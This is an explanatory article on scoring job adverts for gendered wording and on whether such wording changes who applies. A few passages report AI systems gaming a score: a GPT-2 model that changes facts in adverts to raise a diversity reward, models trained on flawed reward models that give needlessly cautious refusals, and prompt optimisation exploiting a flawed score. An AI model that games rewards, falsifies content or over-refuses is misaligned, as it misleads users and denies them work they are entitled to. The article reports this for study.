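# Optimising text against word-list measures of inclusivity, toxicity and tone

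## How word lists score text and how systems rewrite text to raise the score

Many organisations now score writing for social qualities, such as how inclusive a job advert is or how toxic a comment is. The simplest way to get a score is from a word list (also called a lexicon), a fixed set of words sorted in advance into categories such as "masculine", "toxic" or "negative". A program counts the listed words in a text, and people read the count as a measure of the quality. Any number read this way, whether it comes from a list or a machine-learning model, is a value score. The outcome is what the score is supposed to represent in the world, such as who applies for a job, who gets it, or who gives up on a discussion.

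Optimisation here means changing a text, or a model that writes text, to raise the score. Recruiters edit job adverts until a website gives them a better score, managers ask language models for "inclusive" drafts, and researchers train models with the score itself as the goal. Researchers disagree about whether raising the score also changes the intended outcome.

### Scoring an advert

A common way to score the gendered wording of a job advert is to subtract and divide:

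$$S = \frac{F - M}{N}$$

Here $F$ is the number of listed feminine words in the advert, $M$ the number of listed masculine words and $N$ the total number of words. A positive score means that the advert leans feminine. Take this invented advert, which is 50 words long:

> Leading haulage firm seeks confident, independent planner for its Leeds depot. You will schedule forty lorries a day, take calls from drivers and customers, and support the night manager. The post carries a competitive salary of £31,000 for 37 hours a week, Monday to Friday, with 25 days' paid holiday.

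*Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) provides the usual list. It has 42 masculine entries and 40 feminine ones, many of them stems, so "compet*" matches "competitive", "competing" and "competition". Four words in the advert match the masculine list (leading, confident, independent, competitive) and one matches the feminine list (support), so the score is (1 − 4)/50, or −0.06. If the advert instead calls the firm "trusted" rather than "leading" and seeks a "dependable, cooperative" planner, it has four feminine words and one masculine, and the score rises to +0.06. The planner's duties, pay and hours are unchanged.

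That is a very large change by the standards of real adverts. Masculine words make up 8% of the haulage advert. They averaged 0.83% in the 493 online adverts that Gaucher and colleagues sampled from Canadian job sites, and 1.09% in 3,640 adverts for student placements. Only the adverts that they wrote for their laboratory experiments came near the invented one, at 8.4%. Castilla and Rho, who scored 296,000 American postings for a later study, found that one standard deviation of their "femininity score" was 0.005, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women*. If they built their score the same way, one standard deviation is a net change of two words in a 400-word advert, and the haulage firm's edit covers 24 standard deviations.

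Subtracting one percentage from the other treats masculine and feminine wording as opposite ends of a single scale, which the data from Gaucher and colleagues do not support. They reported the two percentages separately for each advert and found them almost unrelated (the correlations were 0.10 and 0.05). Only the masculine words distinguished adverts for male-dominated jobs from those for female-dominated ones. In the online sample, they made up 0.97% of the text in adverts for jobs such as plumber and engineer, against 0.70% for jobs such as nurse and bookkeeper. The feminine words, which form the other half of the formula, showed no reliable difference in either sample.

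### Where the lists come from

Psychologists made the first big dictionaries of this sort, to study what people's language reveals about them. The most widely used is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a study of how language models recommend men and women for jobs, describes how the current version sorts words into over 100 categories and reports the proportion of a text that falls into each. Gaucher and colleagues ran their own list through an earlier version of the same software. They had assembled it from published lists of "agentic" words (about achievement and independence, which people associate with men) and "communal" words (about care and connection, which people associate with women), together with older inventories of masculine and feminine character traits. Because they drew the words from stereotypes about people, and not from data on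 who applied for which jobs, the feminine list contains "nag", "whin*" and "submissive", which few employers have put in an advert.

Other list-makers have asked crowds to rate words. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023), which compares several gendered lists, describes one for which 175 online workers rated words on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. A cut-off of 5 points gave 77 masculine words, while one just above 5.5 gave only 30. A similar half-point shift on the feminine side reduced the list from 36 words to eight. A text's score therefore depends partly on the list-maker's judgement about where to set the cut-off.

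Older psychological dictionaries did badly in finance. The Harvard General Inquirer, for example, classes "liability" as a negative word, although it is a routine heading in a set of accounts. Tim Loughran, a finance professor, helped to build a replacement in 2011 from companies' own filings, and its negative list now runs to about 2,300 words, Quartz reports. Moderators and programmers have mostly compiled profanity lists by hand, to block or flag comments.

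Lists travel well beyond their first use. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (2020), an economics paper about British employers, turns the 2011 words into a "gender score" for vacancies. Every borrower also takes on the list's blindness to context. Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements*, contrast an employer who wants a "competitive member" for the team with one who offers "competitive remuneration". A count treats the two alike, and in the haulage advert the one masculine word that survived the edit describes the salary. The stems make this worse. "Depend*" catches "salary depending on experience", "respon*" catches every heading that reads "Responsibilities", and "analy*" pushes any advert for a data analyst towards the masculine end whatever else is in it. (The published list also prints "implusive" for "impulsive", so a program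 that copied it letter for letter would miss the word.)

### Scores that do not count a list

Embedding scores avoid one limitation of word lists, because words that appear on no list can still affect the score. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that represents a word or sentence, fitted so that items with similar uses get similar numbers. A program can then score a text by how close its embedding is to those of a masculine or feminine reference group.

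Dikshit and colleagues applied the idea to whole sentences from 6,031 adverts for academic posts in science and engineering. A sentence demanding strong analytical and technical skills was more similar to one about drive and ambition (a similarity of 0.72) than to one about mentoring students (0.41). An algorithm then sorted the sentences into three clusters, which the researchers named agentic, balanced and communal. They chose the names by counting words from the 2011 list in each cluster, so the names still depended on that list. Its masculine words made up 5.38% of the agentic cluster and 1.55% of the communal one.

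Trained classifiers learn from examples labelled with the right answer. Training adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the answer well on new texts. Perspective API, Google's tool for rating how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1, was trained on human ratings. Textio, which sells writing software to recruiters, uses hiring records instead. According to Textio's *Language in your job post predicts the gender of your hire*, a phrase counts as feminine in tone if it predicts a high proportion of women among the applicants, and as masculine if it predicts a high proportion of men. Each advert gets a score between −1 (masculine) and 1 (feminine). The method finds phrases that psychologists would probably not have listed, such as "exhaustive" and "enforcement" for masculine and "catalyst" and "in touch with" for feminine.

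Textio's score is a real advance on a list of stereotypes because it has some link to what applicants did, though only a statistical one. "Enforcement" may well correlate with male applicants because it appears in adverts for jobs that more men apply for. Textio compares each advert with others for similar jobs, which should remove some of that effect but probably not all of it. When SHRM, the American association for human-resources managers, looked into why such words draw more of one sex than the other, neither Textio's spokeswoman nor its chief executive could explain it.

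### The rewriting loop

Gender Decoder, a free website that Kat Matfield built in 2016, is a simple example of the loop. A recruiter pastes in an advert, and the site compares each word with the 2011 list, then shows the matches and an overall verdict. According to University of Oregon staff guidance, the verdict rests mainly on a tally of the two kinds of word. The recruiter changes some of the flagged words and runs the text again. Matfield recommended the site as a way to double-check adverts, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Decoding Gender*, but a recruiter who keeps editing until the verdict changes is optimising the advert for the score.

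Later tools also suggest replacement words. The job board NIJobs added synonyms to the original dictionary for its *Gender Bias Decoder*. Beyond Words Studio's *The Gender Bias Decoder* describes the version the studio designed for the British recruitment site Totaljobs, which recommends alternatives for each flagged word. Textio goes furthest. Its software highlights a phrase as the recruiter types, suggests a better one, grades the whole advert and reports the grades to senior management as "new measures of DEI success" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). This makes the score a target for the organisation as well as the writer. Textio advertises that one client, T-Mobile, reached an average score of 90 and saw 17% more women apply. It gives no comparison group, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the wording and how much from anything else T-Mobile was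 doing to recruit women.

These tools are still in use in 2026. In June, MIT's careers office had a *Gender Decoder* page online that links to Matfield's site. Compono, a hiring-software company, offers a decoder that uses the 2011 stems. It labels an advert by the raw gap between the two counts. A gap of one or two words is a subtle lean, three to five makes the advert "coded", and six or more makes it strongly coded. The decoder ignores length, so three surplus words count as much in a thousand-word advert as in the haulage firm's fifty-word one. Textio still sells its score and its gender meter, and now also writes the first draft. Its newest product helps recruiters run structured interviews and does not deal with the wording of adverts, according to TechIntelPro's *Textio Launches Lavalier Interview Intelligence* (2026).

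With a general-purpose language model, a user can revise text repeatedly without any score. The user writes an instruction such as "make this advert more inclusive", the model produces a version based on patterns in its training data, and the user accepts it or asks again. The result is measured afterwards, if at all, often with a word list. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) asked two models to rewrite sentences in feminine, masculine or neutral form, and scored the results by dividing the number of listed gender terms by the total number of words. Sensibly, the study also had people judge whether the meaning had survived.

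An instruction alone may do little to make a model's writing more inclusive. Polish uses masculine nouns by default for mixed groups, and a gender-fair form names both sexes or avoids the choice. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, tested whether models could convert ordinary Polish into such forms. They compared each model's changes with those of human editors using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if the model makes most of the wanted changes and few others. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, scored 0.52 when given only a short request and 3.11 when given a long set of rules in English. With those rules it made about 15% of the wanted changes, but fewer than 2% of all the changes it made were wanted. After training on examples of inclusive editing, it scored 68.68. Bielik-11B is a small model, and larger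 ones follow instructions better. F1 here measures whether the text contains the right forms, not how readers respond to them.

A model can be trained to raise a score without a person revising its text. The model writes a text, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring wording more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The method is called reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. The reward can come from a word list, a classifier, or a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

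Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to rewrite job adverts in this way. They avoided word lists and tried to get closer to the outcome. A simulated recruitment engine picked the candidate profiles most similar to each advert, and the reward was higher the closer those candidates came to a target mix of sexes and locations. (Running the engine at every step was too slow, so the model learned from a stored set of adverts with scores attached.)

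On posts from the technology forum Hacker News, the diversity score improved by 14%. But the forum profiles did not state anyone's sex, so the researchers had assigned it at random, and the gender half of the score could not reflect any real difference between women and men. On data from a real hiring platform, the score worsened from −20.96 to −22.67 (numbers nearer zero are better). Some edits were what a diversity consultant might suggest, such as replacing "maniacally focused on" with "dedicated to". Others changed the facts, replacing "NVIDIA" with "MIT" and "Princeton" with "Paris". Korkmaz and colleagues describe such errors as relatively infrequent, though they did not count them systematically, and they expect a recruiter to check each draft. The reward did not discourage these errors, because a false advert that matched a more varied set of profiles received a higher reward than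 a true one that did not.

### What a higher score can mean

Three questions apply to every system described so far. The first is validity, or how well a score measures what it is named after. Counting "competitive" in "competitive salary" is a small failure of validity, and a score that rises when an advert moves a job from Princeton to Paris is a larger one. The second is causal effect, or whether changing only the words changes the outcome. The third is survival, or whether a link between score and outcome that held in ordinary text still holds once people or models write with the score in mind.

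A score can do well on the first and still fail the other two. Suppose that a firm's culture shapes both how it writes its adverts and who wants to work there:

```
              workplace culture
               /             \
              v               v
   wording of advert - -?- -> who applies
              |
              v
         value score
```

The solid arrows are enough to make the score a decent predictor, even if the dotted one does not exist. Suppose 100 of 200 firms have a welcoming culture, and women make up 40% of their applicants, compared with 20% at the other 100 firms. Welcoming firms write feminine-leaning adverts 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time, but the wording has no effect on who applies. If every advert draws the same number of applicants, women make up 36% of applicants for feminine-leaning adverts and 24% for the rest. Anyone with this data would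 find a 12-point gap and might well buy software to close it. If all 200 firms then edit their adverts until the score is positive, the overall share of women among applicants stays at 30%, and the score no longer distinguishes welcoming firms from the others.

If the dotted arrow exists, editing will help to some extent, but measuring how much requires an experiment. Records of past adverts and applicants are not enough alone, because they mix the two routes together. Researchers would need to vary the wording while keeping the job the same, as Gaucher and colleagues did in the laboratory with students.

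The loss of information in the last step of the example is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measured once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary targets in 1975. The link can fail because a correlation breaks, as in the example, or because writers find wording that satisfies only the measure, as when companies replace negative words in the finance dictionary with synonyms that it omits. Language models do the same under training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples from models trained on an imperfect reward model, including needlessly cautious refusals and long-winded answers to simple requests.

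The effect does not require training. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), researchers left the model unchanged and used an automatic procedure to revise its written instructions to raise a deliberately flawed score. Performance on the intended task generally fell. When they had a language model delete the passages that explained how to exploit the flaw, the score dropped and performance on the intended task improved.

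## The view that wording changes who applies

Some researchers hold that the wording of a job advert itself affects who applies. For example, a woman who could do the job well might read that a firm wants "dominant", "competitive" people, decide that she would not fit in, and not apply. If enough readers react like this, an employer can change who applies by changing the words, and a score that tracks the wording is worth raising.

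### Adverts that ask for a man or a woman

The best evidence comes from adverts that state a preference outright. In a 1973 experiment that Gaucher and colleagues recount, the psychologists Sandra and Daryl Bem asked women to rate jobs from an American newspaper. Half saw the jobs in separate columns for men and women, as the newspaper had printed them, and half saw a single alphabetical list. Those who saw the single list liked the male-dominated jobs better, even though both versions carried a notice that employers would consider either sex.

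Those were ratings, not applications. American employers had given up separate columns by 1973, but employers in some other countries went on asking for men or women, and economists could later watch what job seekers did when the requests disappeared. On 1 March 2019 a Chinese job board deleted them overnight, without warning. Kuhn and Shen (2023), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, counted callbacks, meaning favourable replies from employers. Women's share of callbacks rose by 61% at jobs that had asked for men, and men's share rose by 146% at jobs that had asked for women. (These are relative changes. A share of 10% that grows by 61% becomes about 16%.)

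Most of the change came from who applied. In a 2021 summary of the results, Kuhn and Shen reported that a woman who applied for a job whose employer had asked for men had about the same chance of success after the ban as before it. Employers treated the new applicants surprisingly well, which suggests that many of the requests had expressed weak preferences or outdated stereotypes. Kuhn and Shen also found that the job titles that became more mixed were not the most gendered ones, and that a disproportionate number of them were low-paid.

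Austria effectively ended the same practice in 2005, and Card and colleagues followed the effects as far as hiring in *Gender Preferences in Job Vacancies and Workplace Gender Diversity*. According to Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, ending requests for men raised the share of women hired. Before the bans, 12.5% of the Chinese adverts and 20% of the Austrian ones had asked for men.

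Both are natural experiments on real job seekers, and in China the platform changed the text of the adverts while the jobs stayed the same. But a woman who reads a request for a man also learns something about her chances, and she may skip the advert only to avoid a wasted application. The bans therefore show that a few words can redirect applications, but leave open whether "competitive" can too.

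### Wording and the job it describes

*Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2025) looks for a milder version of the effect in 157,888 adverts and 6.45 million applications on an Indian job site. About 8% of the adverts asked for a man or a woman. An earlier version of the paper, *Words Matter* (2022), compares adverts for the same occupation in the same state. Women's share of applicants was about 15.5 percentage points higher when the employer asked for a woman than when the employer stated no preference, and almost 10 points lower when the employer asked for a man. These are large differences, since women made up roughly a third of applicants overall.

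The remaining 92% of adverts, which stated no gender preference, are more useful for the question of tone. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise adverts that asked for a woman, using only the text outside the request itself, and then scored the remaining adverts with it. The more an advert read like one for a woman, the more women applied. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 5% lower advertised pay, again within the same occupation and state.

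Women on the site applied for jobs that paid 3.7% less than the jobs that men of the same age, education and state applied for. Explicit requests account for 7% of that gap, and requests and wording together account for 17%, which is only about 0.6 percentage points of pay. The 17% is not a causal estimate, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, because they could not see whether applicants were married or had children, which might affect both the adverts people choose and the pay they accept.

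A further difficulty is that much of the "wording" in this study describes the work itself. The terms that marked an advert as male included night shifts, weekend work, travel and relocation. Adverts with these terms paid more and drew a smaller share of women, probably because some women will accept lower pay for regular hours. Deleting "night shift" from an advert does not change the job's hours. Skills such as book-keeping or make-up, which marked an advert as female and were associated with more women applying, are also part of the job.

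Words about personality were closer to pure tone, and for these words the pattern reversed. Employers who wanted women asked for someone "punctual" or "pleasant", or for a "smile", but these words went with a smaller share of women among the applicants. The employers' idea of feminine language was evidently a bad guide to what women would apply for, which is a worrying result for anyone who builds a word list from stereotypes.

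The workforce can also influence an advert's wording. *Language in job advertisements*, a study of 28.6 million British adverts from 2018 to 2023, used instrumental variables, which are outside sources of variation, to separate the two directions of influence. It concluded that wording and workforce affect each other. A correlation between masculine words and male applicants therefore combines at least the effect of the words, the nature of the job and the habits of the people who already do it.

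### The same job in different words

Gaucher and colleagues first looked for correlations, then ran experiments that varied the wording of adverts for the same job. Adverts in male-dominated fields used modestly more masculine wording, by 0.40 standard deviations in the online sample and 0.24 among student placements. The gaps in feminine wording were 0.13 and 0.03, and chance could explain either.

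Gaucher and colleagues found no difference in feminine wording between adverts in male-dominated fields and other adverts. One theory of gender roles predicts that adverts borrow the traits of the people who usually do a job, so adverts for nurses should be full of feminine words. Because they did not find this, the researchers preferred social dominance theory, on which institutions develop habits that keep lower-status groups out of high-status work. A null result is weak evidence for that theory, and they concede in a footnote that it could also have accommodated the opposite finding. For employers, the result means that adding feminine words to adverts in male-dominated fields does not correct a shortage, since those adverts have no fewer feminine words than others.

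The researchers wrote short adverts for six jobs, from plumber to nurse, each in a masculine and a feminine version. One masculine версion described a hospital as "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", while the feminine version described it as "committed to providing top quality health care". Canadian psychology students read the adverts online for course credit. In the first two experiments, each student read one advert for each job, three in each style. In the third, each woman read one advert for an estate agent. The last column below shows the difference in ratings between the two versions, divided by the spread of the ratings. A positive number means the feminine version was rated higher.

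| Participants | Rating | Masculine version | Feminine version | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 women, 15 men | Women in the job (0–20) | 9.06 | 10.26 | 0.24 |
| 63 women | Appeal (1–7) | 4.16 | 4.50 | 0.24 |
| 63 women | Belonging (1–7) | 3.98 | 4.31 | 0.25 |
| 33 men | Appeal (1–7) | 4.61 | 4.22 | −0.30 |
| 33 men | Belonging (1–7) | 4.23 | 3.99 | −0.19 |
| 118 women | Appeal (1–7) | 3.86 | 4.34 | 0.42 |
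| 118 women | Belonging (1–7) | 3.71 | 4.09 | 0.39 |
| 118 women | Own skill (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.99 | 0.08 |

Each step on the 0–20 scale stood for five percentage points, so students guessed that the share of women in a job was about six points lower when its advert used masculine words. Women found those jobs less appealing and expected to fit in less well. Men tended the other way, but the effect was too weak to establish anything with only 33 men. In the first two experiments the researchers asked what had affected people's judgements of each advert, and nobody mentioned the wording.

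The type of job affected the women's rankings more than the wording did. When the 63 women ranked the six adverts, masculine wording lowered a job by about half a place on average, even though masculine words made up 8.4% of the text. Plumbing and engineering jobs ranked about 1.4 places lower than jobs in sales or property. Four of the 96 students ranked the adverts incorrectly and were excluded from the analysis.

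The experiments compared masculine adverts with feminine ones but not with neutral ones, so they cannot show whether masculine words drove women away or feminine words attracted them. The usual advice to recruiters, to remove masculine words, assumes the first.

### Why belonging matters to the argument

Masculine words in a job advert might put women off because they suggest that the job needs skills that fewer women than men think they have. If so, deleting the words would withhold information, and many of the extra applicants might not suit the job. But if women think they could do the work and are put off only because they expect to feel out of place, the employer is losing capable applicants. In that case the words have little to do with the duties, and the employer can replace them without misleading anybody.

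The estate-agent experiment tested these explanations against each other. Women rated their ability to do the job almost identically under the two wordings, but their sense of belonging changed. In a separate sample of 73 students, wording made no difference to how much skill or training people thought the jobs required. Gaucher and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. With perceived skill held constant, the estimated effect of masculine wording on job appeal through belonging was −0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.01). The analysis found no reliable effect through perceived skill.

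That interval only just excludes zero, and half of the path is not experimental. The women were randomly assigned to adverts, so the wording did cause the drop in belonging. But the link from belonging to appeal is a correlation between answers on the same questionnaire, and some of the questions were similar. One belonging item was "I could fit in well at this company", and one appeal item was that the company "seems like a great place to work". A woman who disliked the advert for an unrelated reason could have given low ratings on both. The finding on skill is more secure because it needs only the comparison between adverts.

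A sense of not belonging can also be accurate. The students inferred from masculine wording that fewer women worked in the job, and the adverts collected in the earlier studies suggest this is a reasonable guess. Gaucher and colleagues speculate that the reaction is useful because it helps women avoid hostile workplaces. If so, an employer who rewrites the advert and changes nothing else removes a useful warning.

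### Can students stand in for job seekers?

Chaturvedi and colleagues criticise the psychological experiments in general for basing claims about a labour market on a few hundred students filling in questionnaires for course credit, and note that none of the experiments looked at actual applications. Gaucher and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They point out that serious job seekers might read adverts more closely than students do, or might apply for everything in their field and ignore the tone. They defend the unusually heavy wording of their adverts by arguing that a job seeker may read dozens or hundreds of milder ones, so that the total "dose" is similar. This assumes that small effects add up from one advert to the next, which they did not test.

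Later experiments have moved beyond students, with mixed results. In *Sounds like a fit!*, Hentschel, Braun and colleagues studied German adverts for career development programmes. In the first of two experiments, 329 students watched a recruiter describe a programme on video. Women felt that they would belong less, and were less inclined to apply, when a male recruiter used masculine rather than feminine wording. This difference disappeared when the recruiter was a woman. However, the two versions differed in more than wording, since in the masculine one the actors also spoke in a deeper, tougher voice and the organisation had a man's name.

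The second experiment presented written scenarios to 545 employees. Masculine wording again put women off, but a female recruiter offset this only among younger women. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender affected men in either experiment. Hentschel and colleagues answer the objection that only students react this way, though they too measured intentions to apply rather than actual applications.

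Seong and Parker (2023), in *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?*, repeated the 2011 work and found the original result for start-ups but not for established firms. This is a problem for the general claim that wording changes who applies, since established firms place many of the adverts that recruiters now run through a decoder.

There is evidence on behaviour for other changes of wording. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) report a large German field experiment in which gender-fair job titles raised women's applications in business and management by roughly half. According to Del Carpio and Fujiwara, Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that women did better in college entrance exams when the language was gender-neutral. Exam candidates have already turned up, have no employer to assess, and face real consequences from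 their scores, so if the result holds, language can affect performance as well as choice. But the result concerns grammatical gender, and gives no reason to think that replacing "competitive" with "cooperative" would have the same effect.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect effects as large as those in the laboratory when advertising a real vacancy. It casts less doubt on the direction of the effects, since employees reacted as students had. Showing that stereotyped words change real applications requires a test with a live advert.

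### Removing masculine words from a live advert

In *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*, He and Kang (2025) replaced masculine words with neutral ones. They avoided feminine words because an advert that asks for warmth may lead employers to mark down women who do not seem warm, a danger that Gaucher and colleagues had also raised. They report four studies with 37,920 people, of whom 32,834 were applicants in a correlational study and only 790 took part in a randomised experiment.

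The correlational study covered 576 adverts from a large Canadian company. In an earlier draft of the study, women made up 41% of applicants for adverts with below-average masculine wording and 34% for those with above-average masculine wording, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*. As with the Indian figures, the adverts were for different jobs, so the seven-point gap may reflect the jobs rather than the wording.

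The field test used a single entry-level job, which a Canadian investment firm advertised about once a month. In January 2019 the firm switched to a version of the advert that the researchers had edited. Kang and He explain in *A fair hiring hack* that they replaced words on the 2011 list, along with "entrepreneurial" and phrases such as "passion for capital markets", and checked with the firm's recruiters that the content had not changed. Masculine words fell from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%, and feminine words rose from 0.61% to 0.89%. In a 400-word advert that would mean about four fewer masculine words and one more feminine word, an edit that a real recruiter might make. The proportion of women among applicants rose at once by about four per cent (presumably percentage points) and was still higher ten months later.

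This is the most direct evidence that removing stereotyped words changes what job seekers do, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of one post at one firm, with no similar post left unedited. The sudden rise counts against a slow trend, such as growing interest in finance among women, but does not rule out some other change at the firm that winter. UCLA Anderson Review adds that applications from both sexes rose after the edit. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if the job had become more attractive or visible for some other reason. A single post is also weak evidence against the near-null result that Castilla and Rho obtained from 296,000 postings.

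He and Kang expected some of the extra applicants to be men. In their pilot study of 793 people, almost a third of the men reacted badly to examples of masculine wording. The researchers had pointed the wording out to them, whereas the Canadian students in 2011 never noticed it. One man wrote that men hold other men to stricter standards of masculinity, so he would worry about getting on with his colleagues. At the investment firm, the increase in male applicants came mainly from men whose first names are less exclusively male. He and Kang used these names as a rough sign of how strongly a man identifies with being a man.

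In the randomised experiment, 790 people saw either the original or the edited advert, under an invented company name. Kang and He focused on those who had worked in male-dominated industries. Men as a whole liked the two versions equally, but men who identified less strongly than average with being male preferred the edited one, and greater belonging again accounted statistically for the difference. Among women, only those who identified strongly with being female preferred it. In the earlier draft, the edited advert had appealed to women however strongly they identified with being female, so the subgroup results are best treated as provisional. The broader idea that masculine wording also puts off some men is plausible. If it is right, employers may be able to remove such wording without gaining applications from one sex at the expense of the other.

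Some of the edits did more than remove a masculine word. "Entrepreneurial spirit" became "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas", which replaces a trait with a description of what the person would do. This plausibly helps, because a reader deciding whether she has an entrepreneurial spirit may picture a typical entrepreneur and find that he is a man, but she can judge from her own experience whether she pursues new ideas. The Indian adverts also support this, since demands for a pleasant or punctual personality went with fewer women even though employers associated those traits with women. That is only a correlation, and He and Kang changed traits and masculine tone together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. Anyone relying on a decoder that counts words would attribute the whole improvement to the missing masculine terms.

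An advert can also affect a workplace after people have applied. Cheryan and Muragishi (2025), in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, welcome the field test because laboratory effects do not always appear in messier settings. They suggest that new recruits who do not fit the old culture might gradually change it, or might find that only the advert had changed and conclude that the firm is hypocritical.

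## The view that wording changes too little to matter

Some researchers argue that editing a few stereotyped words in a job advert is a waste of effort, because the work, the occupation's image and the employer's reputation matter much more to people looking for real jobs. They can hold this view and still accept the laboratory results. An employer who deletes "competitive" from an advert, for example, may gain almost nothing even if the word does put some women off.

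### Nearly 300,000 real postings

Emilio Castilla of MIT and Hye Jin Rho of Michigan State University published the main evidence in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023). They obtained two years of records from a North American recruiting platform where job seekers could write to recruiters about postings. According to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*, the data covered close to 300,000 postings, more than 485,000 job seekers and more than 590,000 inquiries. Castilla and Rho started from terms in earlier studies and used word embeddings to score how feminine each posting's language was. They inferred job seekers' sex from first names.

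Women were slightly more likely to inquire about postings with feminine wording. MIT Sloan reports that a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a 0.3% increase in the probability of a woman inquiring compared with a man. Each posting drew about two inquiries on average. If the 0.3% means percentage points, which is the more generous reading, raising the score of 1,000 adverts by one standard deviation would produce six more inquiries from women, out of about 2,000, and six fewer from men. That is one more inquiry from a woman for every 170 adverts rewritten. If it means 0.3% of women's existing share, and that share is about half, each additional inquiry from a woman would require rewriting about 330 adverts.

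The result is still statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an association that large. Significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With 590,000 inquiries, half of them from women, the typical random error in this estimate is about 0.065 percentage points, so an effect of 0.3 points is more than four times the error. With 5,900 inquiries, the error would be 0.65 points, and the same effect could not be distinguished from chance. These calculations treat every inquiry as independent, so the real error is somewhat larger. The large sample also rules out a big association, since the true value probably lies between 0.17 and 0.43 points, and even the top of that range amounts to less than one inquiry per 100 adverts.

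The investment firm's result in He and Kang's field test is surprisingly large compared with these numbers. If Castilla and Rho calculated their score by simple subtraction, the firm's edit moved the advert's score by about 2.4 standard deviations. Their association would then predict a rise of about 0.7 points in women's share, but the actual rise was about four points. This gap adds to the doubts about how much of the rise came from removing masculine words.

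As with the Indian adverts, some of the association may reflect the jobs rather than the tone. Castilla and Rho's feminine words included "flexible", which often refers to working hours. They controlled for other factors, but if some of this bias remains, the true effect of tone is smaller than 0.3%.

Rho had earlier described a similar pattern very differently. In her master's thesis, *Language and prejudice* (2016), she studied close to 150,000 jobs on a recruiting platform and concluded that recruiters' language "strongly influenced" job seekers. As in the later paper, more women inquired about jobs whose postings used more feminine words. Job seekers also tended to use more feminine words in their inquiries when the posting did. A reader who knew only the direction and significance of these results could reasonably have bought software to rewrite adverts, but the small size of the effect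 counts against doing so.

### The experiment with nine adverts

After studying the records, Castilla and Rho ran a randomised experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. About 2,500 people completed a survey, and roughly 1,500 of them then clicked an optional link about a part-time job as a research project assistant. The researchers randomly gave each of these people one of nine adverts, which combined feminine, masculine or neutral wording with a recruiter called Jennifer, a recruiter called John or no named recruiter. The feminine wording included words such as "supportive" and "sensitive", and the masculine wording included words such as "assertive" and "outspoken".

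Women were more interested in the job than men overall, but neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on whether women applied. Everyone saw the same job, but the sample was small. If half of the 1,500 were women, about 250 women saw each wording, and a comparison between two groups of that size can be wrong by up to nine percentage points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed a four-point effect like the one at the investment firm. The case for a negligible effect therefore rests mostly on the platform records, which are a larger sample but were not randomised.

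Castilla called the overall result "unexpected" in *New Research Finds Altering Language of Job Descriptions May Not Help Organizations* (2023), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. He and Rho had tested a practice that many employers had already adopted, partly on the advice of companies selling software to "debias" adverts.

### Changing what the advert asks for

If tone has little effect, an employer might do better to change the requirements. Abraham and colleagues tested this at Uber in *Words Matter: Experimental Evidence from Job Applications* (2024), a separate paper from the Indian study with the same main title. They showed 60,000 visitors to the company's careers site one of two versions of the adverts for more than 600 corporate jobs. According to the trial's registration, Abraham's *Job Credentials In the Labor Market* (2018), they edited one version to remove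 optional credentials such as "PhD preferred" and adjectives such as the "excellent" in "excellent coding skills", and to reword vague demands like "think like your enemy".

In her plan for the trial, Abraham cited anecdotal evidence that women hold back from applying when they do not meet every requirement. If so, a shorter list should attract more women. Applications rose by 7%, but by similar amounts for men and women, so the edit did not make the pool more diverse. It attracted men of all skill levels, but among women it attracted less skilled applicants and put off some highly skilled ones. Perhaps women with doctorates had taken "PhD preferred" as a sign that Uber would value their degrees, though the trial did not establish this.

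Uber's edits made the jobs look less demanding. Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni instead told people exactly what the employer demanded, in *Whether to Apply* (2024). An earlier version, *When to Apply?* (2021), sets out the reasoning as a simple model. A person applies if

$$P A_1 + (1-P)A_0 - c \ge A$$

where $P$ is the chance she gives herself of getting the job, $A_1$ is what the job is worth to her, $A_0$ is what she has if the employer rejects her, $c$ is the cost of applying and $A$ is what she has if she does not apply. If a rejected applicant simply keeps her present job, $A_0$ equals $A$ and the condition becomes $P \ge c/(A_1 - A)$. Suppose the new job is worth £5,000 more to her than the old one, and an application costs her £500 worth of time. She will apply if she thinks her chance is at least 10%.

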